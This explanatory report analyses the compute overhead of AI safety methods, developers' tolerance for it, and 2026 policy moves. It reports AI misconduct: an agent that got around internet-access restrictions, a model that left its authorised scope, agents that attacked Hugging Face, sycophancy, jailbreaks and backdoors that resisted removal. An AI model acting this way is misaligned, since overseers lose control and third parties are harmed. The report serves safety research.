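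To prove that the overhead ratio must grow, someone would have to show both that every safe system needs at least a certain amount of compute and that an unaligned system can do the same tasks with much less. Proofs of the first kind are rare even for exactly defined problems, so the lack of a proof that the ratio must grow is only weak evidence that it won't.

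## How can experiments tell a constant overhead from a growing one?

No one has proved that the overhead ratio must grow or that it must stay constant, so researchers have to measure it. To see whether it grows, they need to train ordinary and safe models at several scales and compare how fast the two kinds improve.

### The exponent test

Suppose the error of ordinary models falls as A·C^(−b), where C is training compute, and the error of safe models falls as A'·C^(−b'). A larger scaling exponent (b or b') means that error falls faster as compute rises, while A and A' set how high the error starts.

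An ordinary model trained with compute C and a safe model trained with compute C' have the same error when

A'·C'^(−b') = A·C^(−b)

Solving for C' gives

C' = (A'/A)^(1/b') · C^(b/b')

and dividing by C gives the overhead ratio:

r(C) = (A'/A)^(1/b') · C^(b/b' − 1)

If the exponents are equal, C drops out and the overhead is a constant factor, though it can still be large. When both exponents are 0.05, a safe model whose error is 10 per cent higher at every scale needs 1.1^20, or about 6.7, times the compute. The ratio grows as a power of C if b' is smaller than b, and falls if b' is larger, in which case the safe method eventually needs less compute.

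Take b = 0.05 and b' = 0.045. The ratio grows as C^0.11, so it rises about 2.8-fold over four orders of magnitude. But at equal compute, the safe model's error rises by only 4.7 per cent relative to the ordinary model's over the same range. An experiment that covers two orders of magnitude has to detect a change of 2.3 per cent. The table shows the changes over four orders of magnitude for other values of b', with b fixed at 0.05.

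| b' | Power of C in the ratio | Overhead ratio | Safe model's relative error at equal compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.055 | −0.09 | Falls by more than half | Falls 4.5% |
| 0.05 | 0 | Constant | Constant |
| 0.0475 | 0.05 | Rises 1.6-fold | Rises 2.3% |
| 0.045 | 0.11 | Rises 2.8-fold | Rises 4.7% |
| 0.04 | 0.25 | Rises 10-fold | Rises 9.6% |
| 0.025 | 1 | Rises 10,000-fold | Rises 26% |

A good experiment can show that the power is probably below some limit, though none can show that it is exactly zero. Such a limit may be enough for a developer. In an earlier example, a method's ratio started at 2 and had to stay below 5 while compute grew 10,000-fold, so the power had to be below about 0.1.

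### How experiments can mislead

Two sizes are never enough, because a straight line fits any two points perfectly and leaves no way to judge the noise. Canale gives a formula for how precisely an experiment can measure a power. To measure the power with a margin of error of 0.1 either way, using five sizes spread evenly over two orders of magnitude, the measured ratios must scatter by no more than about 11 per cent around the fitted line. The limit is less than 3 per cent for three sizes over the same range, and 23 per cent for five sizes over four orders of magnitude.

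To keep the scatter to 11 per cent, researchers have to measure errors to within about half a per cent, because a 1 per cent difference in error corresponds to about 20 per cent more compute when the scaling exponent is 0.05.

Fits to small models can also give the wrong power even when the measurements are exact. Canale proves that if overhead is the sum of parts that grow as different powers of model size, a fit to small models underestimates how fast the total grows in large ones. Suppose that in a small model, 99 per cent of a method's overhead grows as N^0.5 and 1 per cent as N^1.5, where N is the number of parameters. At that size, the total grows roughly as N^0.51. When N is 100 times larger, the two parts are about equal and the total grows in proportion to N. When N is 10,000 times larger, the total grows as N^1.49. A fit can instead overestimate the growth if some part of the overhead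 stops growing or disappears in larger models.

Tuning matters too, because a training method works well only with a suitable model size, amount of data and learning rate (the size of each SGD correction). Developers have spent years finding good settings for ordinary training, so a new safety method often starts at a disadvantage. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits*, a study of image classifiers discussed below, a robust model with 79 million parameters beat the previous best, which had 267 million, on the same training budget and was more than three times as efficient in FLOP. Measuring the overhead of robustness with the older, oversized model could therefore have overstated it about threefold. In the example with exponents of 0.05 and 0.045, that error would be larger than the overhead's whole rise over four orders of magnitude.

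Error also usually falls towards a floor above zero, because no model can predict everything in its data. A safety method can raise this floor. Suppose the ordinary error is 0.10 + 0.10·x^(−0.2), where x is compute relative to the smallest experiment, and the safe error is 0.11 + 0.10·x^(−0.2). To match the ordinary model, the safe model needs 1.7 times the compute at the smallest scale, 4.2 times at x = 100, and 146 times at x = 10,000. At x = 100,000 the ordinary model's error reaches 0.11, which the safe model can never reach, so the ratio becomes infinite. Both curves have the same exponent, so comparing the exponents alone would wrongly suggest a constant factor.

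Finally, a single test of capability isn't enough, because a method's overhead could be constant on one task and growing on another.

### Preference training

Preference training adjusts a model according to people's judgements of its answers, as OpenAI did with InstructGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) gives the compute for the 175-billion-parameter version in petaflop/s-days (about 8.6 × 10^19 FLOP each). Training the model to imitate written examples took 4.9 petaflop/s-days, and reinforcement learning on human ratings took 60. Training GPT-3 had taken 3,640, so the two stages added less than 2 per cent, a ratio of about 1.02. The figures exclude failed and experimental runs and cover only one model size.

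The ratio also leaves out lost performance. OpenAI reduced the losses by mixing some of GPT-3's original training text into the reinforcement learning. The resulting model beat GPT-3 on HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible endings, but still did worse on two reading tests and on translation. In a review of earlier work, Canale describes another experiment, which compared models of several sizes. Training on human feedback made models below about 10 billion parameters less capable, but improved the results of models with 13 and 52 billion on tests without worked examples. This suggests that the overhead falls with scale, at least for that family of models and those tests.

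Developers now do far more training after pretraining, but much of it has nothing to do with safety. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) lists the GPU-hours used to build a model from an existing one: about 35,100 for further pretraining, 17,200 for training with example answers and 763 for reinforcement learning. The last two stages together used about half as many GPU-hours as the first. But the list leaves out the original model's pretraining, and the later stages taught the model to reason as well as to behave. An unaligned benchmark would need much of the same training, so these numbers don't give an overhead ratio for safety.

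This later training can also take a rising share of the total. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) examined how best to divide a compute budget between pretraining and reinforcement learning, using models of 20 to 680 million parameters. For the smallest model, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5 to 32 per cent as the budget grew. The experiment was about reasoning, but it suggests that the 2 per cent measured for InstructGPT may not hold at other scales.

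The compute for each training example is easier to predict. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Preference Re-ranking* (2025) counts it in forward passes, or single runs of the network over a text. Training on pairs of better and worse answers takes twice as much data as training on single answers. Methods that keep generating and scoring new answers need nine more forward passes for each prompt, plus the generation itself, which the paper counts as about 240 passes per answer. That last figure assumes the model reprocesses the whole text for every new token, which most software now avoids. None of these numbers depends on the size of the model, so if the number of examples stays fixed, the compute for preference training grows only in proportion to N. Pretraining compute grows faster than that when developers also enlarge the training text. The studies of fitted powers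 below begin to answer whether the number of examples can stay fixed.

### Classifiers around the model

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a defence against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get harmful information out of a model despite its safeguards. One classifier checks each prompt and another checks the answer as the model writes it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that the defence added 23 per cent to the compute, a run-time ratio of 1.23, and refused 0.38 per cent of users' queries.

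Cunningham and colleagues then built a system that uses less compute. A probe, which is a very small classifier applied to the internal calculations the model has already done, checks each exchange first. It flagged about 5.5 per cent of traffic as suspicious, and a larger classifier then checked those exchanges too. The system refused 0.05 per cent of queries and used 3.5 per cent as much compute as the team's version of the earlier defence. If that version also had an overhead of 23 per cent, the new system's overhead is about 0.8 per cent, a ratio of 1.008.

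This estimate is rough because the two systems protected different models and some of the saving came from newer classifiers and better software. In an intermediate design, an updated classifier alone cut compute to a third.

A fair comparison also has to hold safety equal. Testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts on the new system, compared with 13 in 695,000 on the earlier one. At the earlier rate, they would have found 3.7 on average, with about a 12 per cent chance of finding one or none. The new system has much lower overhead and is probably at least as robust, but these counts don't firmly establish that it is more robust.

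Anthropic did not test how the overhead changes with the size of the protected model, but we can work out part of the answer for the probe. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that the probe takes about 377,000 FLOP per token for a model with 27 billion parameters. The model takes about 54 billion, so the probe adds seven parts in a million. The probe's compute grows with the number of layers times their width, while the model's grows roughly with the number of layers times the width squared. The probe's share therefore shrinks as models get wider, so its overhead is sublinear.

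The larger classifier's overhead is harder to predict. It is a constant factor if the classifier has to grow in proportion to the model and always examines the same share of traffic. The overhead is sublinear if a small classifier can keep protecting larger models, although the theorem about hidden harmful prompts limits what such a filter can guarantee.

### Models built to be interpretable

The weight-sparse models of Gao and colleagues have the largest measured overhead of any method here, at 100 to 1,000 times the compute of ordinary models. The researchers trained several sizes but did not fit a power law to the overhead. They explain that much of it arises because AI chips are fastest when they multiply solid blocks of numbers, and scattered nonzero weights break up the blocks. An Nvidia H100 chip can do about 989 trillion operations a second on solid blocks and about 60 trillion on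 everything else. This roughly 16-fold difference comes from the hardware and does not depend on model size.

Another part of the overhead could grow. Software could in principle skip the zero weights when running a sparse model, but during training the method also has to calculate corrections for them, to choose which should become nonzero. If one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, calculating corrections for every weight takes up to 1,000 times as much work as calculating them for the nonzero weights alone. Gao and colleagues found that widening a model while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improved both its capability and its interpretability. But this also reduces the share of weights that are nonzero, so this part of the training overhead rises. They suggest that approximate calculations could avoid much of the work.

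They also found that training on more text improved the models' predictions but generally made the parts that performed each task larger and harder to follow. An experiment that matches models only on predictive accuracy could therefore compare models that differ in interpretability.

In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues at Guide Labs (2026) tested a different kind of interpretability. They added a module that expresses much of a model's internal state in terms of named concepts, taken from a library of more than 33,000. Users can see which concepts contributed to an output, and strengthen or weaken them. The researchers trained two types of language model with and without the module, over three orders of magnitude of compute, and concluded that it imposes a small penalty that stays fixed as compute grows. The module made up 4 per cent of the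 parameters of their model Steerling-8B, and they expect it to make up less than 1 per cent in the largest models.

This is the most direct test of a safety-related method during pretraining, but the offset's effect on overhead depends on which exponents shifted. Madsen and colleagues describe the offset as a shift in the compute-optimal scaling exponents, which normally describe how to divide a growing budget between a larger model and more text. A small shift in those exponents need not change the overhead much. But if the exponent for the model's error shifted by a fixed amount, the ratio would grow, as it does when b' is 0.045 instead of 0.05.

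Fits to small models predicted the error of Steerling-8B to within 0.11 nats, a unit of error in predicting text. If the error were 2.5 nats, 0.11 would be 4.4 per cent of it. With a scaling exponent of 0.05, making up that difference would take about 2.4 times the compute, so a prediction this accurate could still miss a slowly growing ratio. Steerling-8B also scored within about 10 per cent of the average of open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute. That is encouraging, but those models also differed in data and design.

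### Adversarial training

In adversarial training, developers alter training examples to fool the model and then train it to answer them correctly. For each example, ordinary training takes one forward pass through the network and one backward pass to calculate the correction. An attack that improves the altered example in K steps needs K more pairs of passes, so the total is about K + 1 times the ordinary compute, or about 11 times for 10 steps. This factor is constant as long as K stays fixed, but it doesn't include the compute needed to make up for any lost accuracy.

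*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) shows that accuracy is a large part of the problem. It fits scaling laws to robust classifiers of small images and uses them to choose the best model size and amount of data for each compute budget. The best model correctly classified 73.71 per cent of images under a standard set of attacks and 93.68 per cent of unaltered images. Good ordinary classifiers do better on unaltered images, so the ratio for equal accuracy must be higher than K + 1.

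For language models, *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) varied model size and the compute used for attack and defence, and warned that experiments with fixed compute on a few model sizes support only limited conclusions. Canale found in the paper's data that defensive compute grew as N^0.60. Its share of pretraining compute fell from about 0.3 per cent for the smallest model to 0.03 per cent for the largest. These ratios are far below K + 1 because the researchers used adversarial training only to adjust finished models for narrow tasks, such as recognising spam.

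Results for three other tasks gave powers between 0.35 and 0.49. But the smallest models went through 60 rounds of training and the largest only 5, which Canale thinks may have made the power look too small. The four model sizes with the same number of rounds gave a power of 0.25, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.37 to 0.87. In other runs, the developers trained the models against a weaker attack that inserted random tokens. No model then reduced the success of the stronger attack to 10 per cent, so the experiment found no amount of compute that was enough with that training method.

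All these powers assume an attacker with a fixed budget. According to Canale's summary, the original study found that larger models learn robustness from fewer examples, but that attackers gain more from extra compute than defenders do. If attackers become stronger as models grow, developers may have to raise K. For example, if K has to rise tenfold each time training compute rises a thousandfold, the ratio grows roughly as the cube root of compute.

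### Lost reasoning ability

Some methods use little compute but make the model worse at reasoning. *Safety Tax* (2025) trained models to reason, which made them less safe, and then trained them for safety. The second stage restored their safety but reduced their reasoning ability.

The size of the drop depends on the method. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes several attempts to reduce it, including training on safety examples with shorter reasoning and freezing the parameters that matter most for reasoning. *Alignment Pretraining* adds texts about well-behaved AI to the pretraining data and reports only a marginal effect on general capabilities.

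The overhead ratio can grow even if safety training lowers test scores by the same amount at every model size. Suppose safety training lowers a model's score by 3 percentage points, and doubling its training compute would raise the score by 3. Recovering the loss takes twice the compute, so the ratio is 2. If a larger model also loses 3 points but gains only 1 from each doubling, it needs three doublings, and the ratio is 8. Canale recommends converting score changes into compute at every model size, and allowing negative values, because safety training sometimes improves capability.

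### Fitting a power to safety training

Canale also ran new experiments on Qwen2.5, a family of open language models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each experiment used the same method at every model size and measured how many training examples it took to bring a fault below a fixed level. For example, the model could choose false answers to at most 10 per cent of the questions on a test of common misconceptions. Its general knowledge score could not fall by more than two percentage points.

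The compute needed to correct false answers scaled as N^−0.05, so it hardly changed with model size. The compute needed to correct risky stated attitudes, such as a wish for power, scaled as N^0.48. Both clearly grew more slowly than a training budget proportional to N. Larger models needed fewer examples, which offset much of the extra compute per example. Tests on a second model family, Qwen3, with up to 14 billion parameters, gave similar results, although the result for risky attitudes depended heavily on the smallest model.

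These powers are averages, and the power rises within the range. When Canale left out the models below 7 billion parameters, the powers became 0.63 and 0.59. Another fit gave 1.15 and 0.99 for the largest model, with wide margins of error. We would expect this if the cost had several parts and the fastest-growing part was beginning to dominate. At the top of the range, the cost might be growing as fast as N.

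The result also depended on the target. Larger models gave fewer false answers even before the correction, so they needed a smaller reduction to reach 10 per cent. When the target was instead to halve each model's own error rate, the power was 0.57, compared with 0.09 for the original target measured in the same way.

For sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with whatever the user believes, the fitted power of N was 0.89, with a margin of error too wide to tell whether the true power was below 1. The largest model was at first trained only once, and that run went badly. With that run alone, the fitted power among models of 7 billion parameters or more was 1.22. Two more runs of the largest model lowered it to 0.93, which shows how much a single run can affect the fit.

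The last experiment involved a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger. When the trainers knew the trigger, 128 to 256 examples removed the behaviour at every model size. When they didn't, 4,096 examples failed to remove it at four of the five sizes, so a power law could not be fitted. This failure matters more for safety than the slow growth for visible faults, because a system that deliberately hid its goals would resemble a backdoor with an unknown trigger. The compute figures exclude the work of finding faults and the testing, which took 45 to 71 per cent of the computing time for models of 3 billion parameters or more.

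The table lists the measured overheads. "Excluded" means that, for a budget proportional to N, the results are inconsistent with a growing ratio over the whole range tested.

| Method | Where the cost falls | Overhead ratio | Scales tested | Growth in the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference training of InstructGPT | Training | About 1.02, plus losses on some tests | One | Not tested |
| *Constitutional Classifiers* | Run time | 1.23 | One | Not tested |
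| Cunningham and colleagues' cheaper classifiers | Run time | Roughly 1.01 | One | Not tested |
| Weight-sparse models | Training and run time | 100 to 1,000 | Several sizes, no fitted power | Not tested |
| Concept module | Training and run time | 4% of parameters at 8 billion | Three orders of magnitude of compute | Reported as absent, but a slow rise remains possible |
| Adversarial training throughout | Training | About K + 1, plus lost accuracy | Follows from arithmetic | None if K is fixed |
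| Adversarial training of finished classifiers | Training | 1.003, falling to 1.0003 | Eight sizes | Excluded for a fixed attack |
| Correcting false answers and risky attitudes | Training | Very close to 1 | Seven sizes | Excluded on average, possible at the top |
| Correcting sycophancy | Training | Very close to 1 | Seven sizes | Tested, but undecided |
| Removing a backdoor with an unknown trigger | Training | Unknown, because most runs failed | Five sizes | Tested, but undecided |
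| Safety training of reasoning models | Lost reasoning ability | Not converted into compute | No series of sizes | Not tested |

Developers could fill many of these gaps with a modest amount of compute. Five ordinary training runs and five safe ones, at 10^20, 10^21, 10^22, 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP, would take about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP in total, roughly 2 per cent of a single run of 10^26. If developers could measure each model's error to within about 1 per cent, they could estimate the power to within about 0.1. Tuning and repeated runs might multiply the compute several times, but the test would still use much less than one large training run.

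## How large a constant factor can developers accept?

The more efficient classifiers of Cunningham and colleagues add about one per cent to a model's compute, while the sparse models of Gao and colleagues use up to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary models. The largest overhead that developers would accept for safety probably lies between those two figures. Nobody has measured that limit, but several researchers have guessed at it, and the leading developers' decisions in 2026 provide some evidence.

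### Numbers people have named

In the early essay where he set additive overhead as his goal, Christiano guessed that it would be all right if aligned AI cost 10 per cent more, or maybe even twice as much. He thought society could coordinate well enough to bear that. He still kept the stricter goal of additive overhead for his research. He suspected that many designs whose inefficiencies looked minor would turn out to be completely impractical.

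Leike was less hopeful about companies that sell their models. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, he wrote that even a 10 per cent tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, because customers can easily switch between language models. His example was DALL·E 2, an image generator that OpenAI launched with cautious restrictions that hindered some legitimate uses. Stable Diffusion and Midjourney launched with fewer restrictions, and more people adopted them. Leike pointed out that the products also differed in other ways, so the restrictions may not explain the difference in adoption.

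Christiano thought a tax of 10 or even 100 times could be acceptable for AI systems that do alignment research, since they don't compete for customers. Suppose an unaligned AI could do the alignment work for a new system for 1 per cent of that system's development cost. With an overhead ratio of 11, the work would cost 11 per cent. With a ratio of 100, it would cost as much as developing the system, which would about double the cost of the whole project.

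Christiano gave another range in December 2022, in a written discussion with Gabriel Alfour of the AI company Conjecture. He predicted that developers would put 5 to 50 per cent of their investment into alignment, depending on how severe the risks looked. Alfour expected 1 to 5 per cent. If safety takes a share s of total investment, the total is 1/(1 − s) times what developers spend on everything else, so Christiano's range runs from 1.05 to 2 and Alfour's from 1.01 to 1.05. Alfour worried more about what the money would achieve, because he thought funders would struggle to tell good alignment work from bad, or from spending on public relations after a small accident.

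Public pledges and proposals fall in the same range. Gan (2026) mentions two in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*. In 2023 OpenAI pledged 20 per cent of the compute it had secured by then, over four years, to aligning superintelligent AI. In 2024 Bengio and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) suggests a legal minimum, perhaps 25 per cent of a company's compute, for safety research with published results. The ratios of the total to what remains after safety's share are 1.25, 1.5 and 1.33 respectively. OpenAI's pledge applied to a fixed stock of compute, so it would become a smaller share of the total as the company bought more. All three are for research, not the overhead of a particular method, but chips used for one are unavailable for the other.

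### From a factor to a delay

A developer whose safety method has an overhead ratio of k needs k times as much compute to match an unaligned rival. If both developers' compute grows by a factor of g each year, the careful one reaches each level of capability later by

ln k / ln g years

If compute grows fivefold a year, cost ratios of 2 and 10 mean delays of 5 and 17 months. But better algorithms let developers do more with the same compute. Epoch AI has estimated this gain at about threefold a year, which would make effective compute grow 15-fold a year and shorten the delays to about 3 and 10 months.

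The same ratios meant longer delays when progress was slower. In a 2021 podcast interview with Daniel Filan, Christiano said that the compute needed for a given task was halving roughly once a year. At that rate, and with no growth in spending, a ratio of 2 would set a developer back about a year.

| Overhead ratio | Delay at 2-fold growth a year | At 5-fold | At 15-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.7 months | 0.7 months | 0.4 months |
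| 1.5 | 7 months | 3 months | 1.8 months |
| 2 | 12 months | 5 months | 3 months |
| 5 | 28 months | 12 months | 7 months |
| 10 | 40 months | 17 months | 10 months |
| 100 | 80 months | 34 months | 20 months |

However fast the field is moving, a developer with a ratio of 2 has a system it could have built with half the compute without the safety method, so a shorter delay doesn't reduce its disadvantage on any given day. Each month of delay also matters more as progress speeds up, because a rival can do more in that time.

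The last column assumes that the safety method works with every new algorithm. If it doesn't, safe systems might gain only twofold a year from better algorithms while unaligned ones gain threefold. The ratio would then rise by half every year, so it would no longer be a constant factor.

Whether a delay is tolerable depends on how far behind the competition is. Edwards and Emberson estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were roughly four months behind the best models. A developer with a lead of L years can accept a ratio of up to g^L without falling behind. A four-month lead therefore allows a ratio of 1.7 at fivefold yearly growth, or 2.5 at 15-fold growth. A developer that accepted a higher ratio on its own would fall behind models that anyone can use without the safety method. Other leading companies may be much closer, and a one-month lead allows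 a ratio of only 1.14 to 1.25.

The formula works best for a single large training run. If safety takes compute away from research instead, the delay depends on how much research slows. Gan assumes the pace of research grows with the square root of its compute, so halving the compute slows research by a factor of only about 1.4. In his main scenario, AI systems take 18 months at full speed to go from automating all coding to outperforming top human experts, and total compute doubles every six months.

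Under Gan's equations, halving the research share for the whole period delays the end by about 4 months, compared with 6 under the simple formula. Gan allows at most 12 months of delay, to represent a rival who could overtake the company. A 6.5-fold cut in research compute would cause a delay that long. However, the square root and the length of the period are both assumptions.

### Costs that the delay leaves out

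A company that can't raise its budget has to train a weaker model. If error falls as C^-0.05, as in the earlier examples, a ratio of 2 raises the model's error by 3.5 per cent at the same cost, and a ratio of 10 raises it by 12 per cent. The company can sell the weaker model now or a better one later, when its rivals will have improved theirs too.

Run-time overhead can be a bigger burden than the table suggests, because it applies to every answer, and the company may not be able to buy the extra chips. Gan quotes a 2026 filing in which Anthropic describes its compute as one pool divided among research, model development, customers and its own use, and states that demand has historically exceeded capacity. If a company in that position adopts a method that doubles the compute for each answer, it can either serve half as many customers or take compute from research.

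Gan's reference company uses 45 per cent of its compute to serve customers, 50 per cent for research on better models and 5 per cent for safety research. A safety method with a run-time ratio of 2 would raise the share needed to serve the same customers to 90 per cent. If safety research kept its 5 per cent, only 5 per cent would be left for research on better models, a tenfold cut. By Gan's equations, this would delay the end of the 18-month period by about 15 months. Halving the research compute directly would delay it by only about 4 months, so a developer might be able to accept a factor of 2 in research but not at run time.

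The company could also reduce services to its customers and keep its research going at full speed. Gan finds this the better choice when customers could immediately use the compute that research frees at the end of the period, because slowing research would then delay a large improvement in their service. If they couldn't use it, slowing research would hurt them less. In his main scenario, customers give up the equivalent of about 2.1 months of normal service. Using those resources early for safety research cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 per cent, or from 25 to 14 per cent if the initial risk is lower. These figures depend on judgements about risk that Gan put into the model, so they show only that a modest sacrifice could make catastrophe much less likely if those judgements are right.

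Some delays have little to do with compute. Leike reported that OpenAI took about nine months to turn GPT-3 into an aligned model, from collecting prompts to the final human evaluations. InstructGPT's extra training took less than 2 per cent of GPT-3's compute, yet nine months is as long a delay as a ratio of 3.3 would cause at fivefold annual growth, or a ratio of 7.6 at 15-fold. OpenAI later cut the process to three months by reusing data and code. But Leike expected the old techniques to stop working on more capable models, so a developer can't count on the process getting shorter. Kokotajlo judged value learning, which trains advanced AI systems to have human values, to be competitive on cost and very competitive on performance, but not on date, because it would probably be hard to get right.

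### Several methods at once

Developers will probably need more than one safety method, and the overheads can multiply. If one method requires a model that uses 1.5 times as much compute per word, and another makes the model write 1.5 times as many words, together they take 2.25 times the compute. Five methods that each multiply compute by 1.5 in this way take about 7.6 times the compute (1.5^5).

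Because the formula uses logarithms, the delays from each method add up. At fivefold growth, each method causes a delay of 3 months, so all five together cause a delay of 15 months. At 15-fold growth, the total is 9 months.

The total is lower if the methods work separately. If five checkers each use half as much compute as the model, and none has to check the others, the total is 1 + 5 × 0.5 = 3.5 times the model's own compute. That is still more than Christiano thought acceptable, although each checker on its own would be well within his limit.

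Overheads can multiply when developers combine safety methods, so researchers have a practical reason to aim for less overhead than developers could tolerate. If five such methods must together stay within a ratio of 2 and their ratios are equal, each can have a ratio of at most about 1.15. If the limit is 1.1, each can have about 1.02. Even if developers would accept a doubling, one method can use all of it only if it solves the whole problem.

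Factors can also compound over time. Leike warned that this could happen if each generation of AI systems helps align the next and the alignment tax on each new generation is much higher than on the one before. If every generation multiplied the ratio by 1.5, it would reach 7.6 after five generations.

*Can the safety tax be highly concentrated?* proposes using an expensive method only on the riskiest tasks, which can save developers a great deal. If a developer accepts a total cost of 1.1 times the usual and 1 per cent of the work needs the method, that work can cost 11 times as much as usual. Developers may therefore be able to afford such a high ratio for an AI agent that handles a company's security keys, even though customers would not accept it for a chatbot.

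### What developers accepted in 2026

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) claims that the United States and China are rationally minimising the alignment tax because each fears that the other will gain a decisive advantage first. Its evidence is that major AI companies had recently closed safety teams. That is weak evidence about how much overhead a company would accept, since a company can move safety staff elsewhere or drop one research programme and keep others. Developers' actions in 2026 were more mixed.

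In February Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. The company would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). This matches the arithmetic above, where the acceptable ratio depends on the developer's lead and falls to 1 without one.

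That summer, OpenAI paused training of its latest model, GPT-6 Astra, for just over two weeks, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* (2026). In September it stopped training its most capable models again after an agent in a training run got around restrictions on internet access, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). It also shelved the October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

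So at least one company was willing to lose time and sales for safety without being legally required to. But these decisions followed visible failures, including a July incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. A company may accept large losses after such a failure and still refuse a method that costs 50 per cent more in everyday use.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued that developers must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* (2026) quotes his view that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time to advance alignment. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that developers need to pace the frontier.

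In a second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei committed Anthropic to waiting 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, called this far too little. He supposed that AI might need six more generations to reach the dangerous level, in which case the waits would total 84 days. The AI Futures Project suggests that companies do AI research only with models at least nine months old.

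The table converts these delays into the constant factor that would set a developer back by the same amount. The first row is an upper limit, because Anthropic can still use the new model for other work during the 14 days. Christiano's two forecasts come from his discussion with Alfour.

| Delay | Where it comes from | Equivalent ratio at 5-fold growth | At 15-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | Anthropic's waiting period for each model | At most 1.06 | At most 1.11 |
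| 3 to 6 months | Christiano's forecast if the risks look significant but subtle | 1.5 to 2.2 | 2.0 to 3.9 |
| 4 months | Lag of open-weight models | 1.7 | 2.5 |
| 12 months | Largest delay that Gan allows | 5 | 15 |
| 1 to 2 years | Amodei's call, and Christiano's forecast for a typical case that ends badly | 5 to 25 | 15 to 225 |

The first and last rows differ widely. Anthropic has committed itself to a 14-day delay, equivalent to at most about 10 per cent more compute per model, while its head has called for an industry-wide delay of a year or two, which would allow for a factor of at least 5. Both positions make sense for a company that fears being overtaken if it delays alone.

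The equivalence applies only to the time lost. Amodei wants to use that time for research, testing and better operations. Developers who had already lost the year to a safety method's high overhead could not use it for anything else.

Amodei also claims that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for its mission. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), a critical commentary, replies that Anthropic sometimes makes near-term sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes does not. Amodei's claim includes no figures for the revenue or the lead, so we can't infer from it what ratio the company would accept.

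### Would coordination raise the limit?

The EA Forum's *alignment tax* describes Christiano's distinction between reducing the tax and getting developers to accept it, for example by persuading them or helping them to coordinate. If every developer has to use the same safety method, customers can't switch to a cheaper unaligned model, so Leike's reason for thinking that 10 per cent might be too much no longer applies. The developers would still face delayed products and lost benefits, and anyone outside the agreement could overtake them.

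The AI Futures Project expects one kind of rule to greatly increase the overhead developers can accept. Outside assessors would estimate how much each company adds to the risk of an existential catastrophe, and the government would set a maximum, such as 1 per cent a month. Companies would then have a reason to coordinate on algorithms that are safer but ten times less efficient, because these would lower every company's assessed risk. In the project's example, full-speed development carries a 75 per cent risk of an AI takeover, and the rule cuts this to about 40 per cent while keeping the United States ahead of China. The project chose these numbers for illustration and is highly uncertain about them.

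Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* argues that such a rule is unlikely to work. It estimates that AI companies will impose a takeover risk of perhaps 10 or 20 per cent a year. A government that believed this would take much more drastic action than setting a limit, so if a company passes such an assessment, the assessment is probably inaccurate.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, also questions whether developers have a single limit. It describes a developer that shares safety researchers' concerns but has a competitor a year behind. That developer would choose whatever adds the most safety for a given amount of overhead, and its lead would limit the total overhead. By the formula above, a developer willing to use up the whole year's lead could accept a total ratio of 5 to 15.

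A developer that is less worried may act mainly because employees, regulators or the public put pressure on it, and it will then choose measures that satisfy them. It might adopt a measure with high overhead that outsiders can easily check and ignore one with low overhead that they don't understand. For such a developer, lowering a method's overhead factor from 1.3 to 1.1 may matter less than making its benefits easy to demonstrate.

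Countries outside an agreement are the harder problem. How far they lag behind limits the overhead members can accept, just as competitors' lag does for a single company, but that lag can change. The AI Futures Project argues that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, because they would have less capable American models to learn from and less valuable secrets to steal. If so, members could accept a somewhat higher overhead ratio than the initial lag suggests.

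In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project doubts that this is enough. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he concludes that an international agreement is probably necessary. Amodei's plan includes global coordination as its last step, but he insists that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies, according to The Indian Express. Under that condition, a slowdown without China can last only as long as the lead.

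Governments have offered little help so far. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* (Alberto, 2026) reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown and that China's Global Times described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. On 29 September, Trump and six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, 2026), but it is voluntary, so each company still decides how much overhead to accept.

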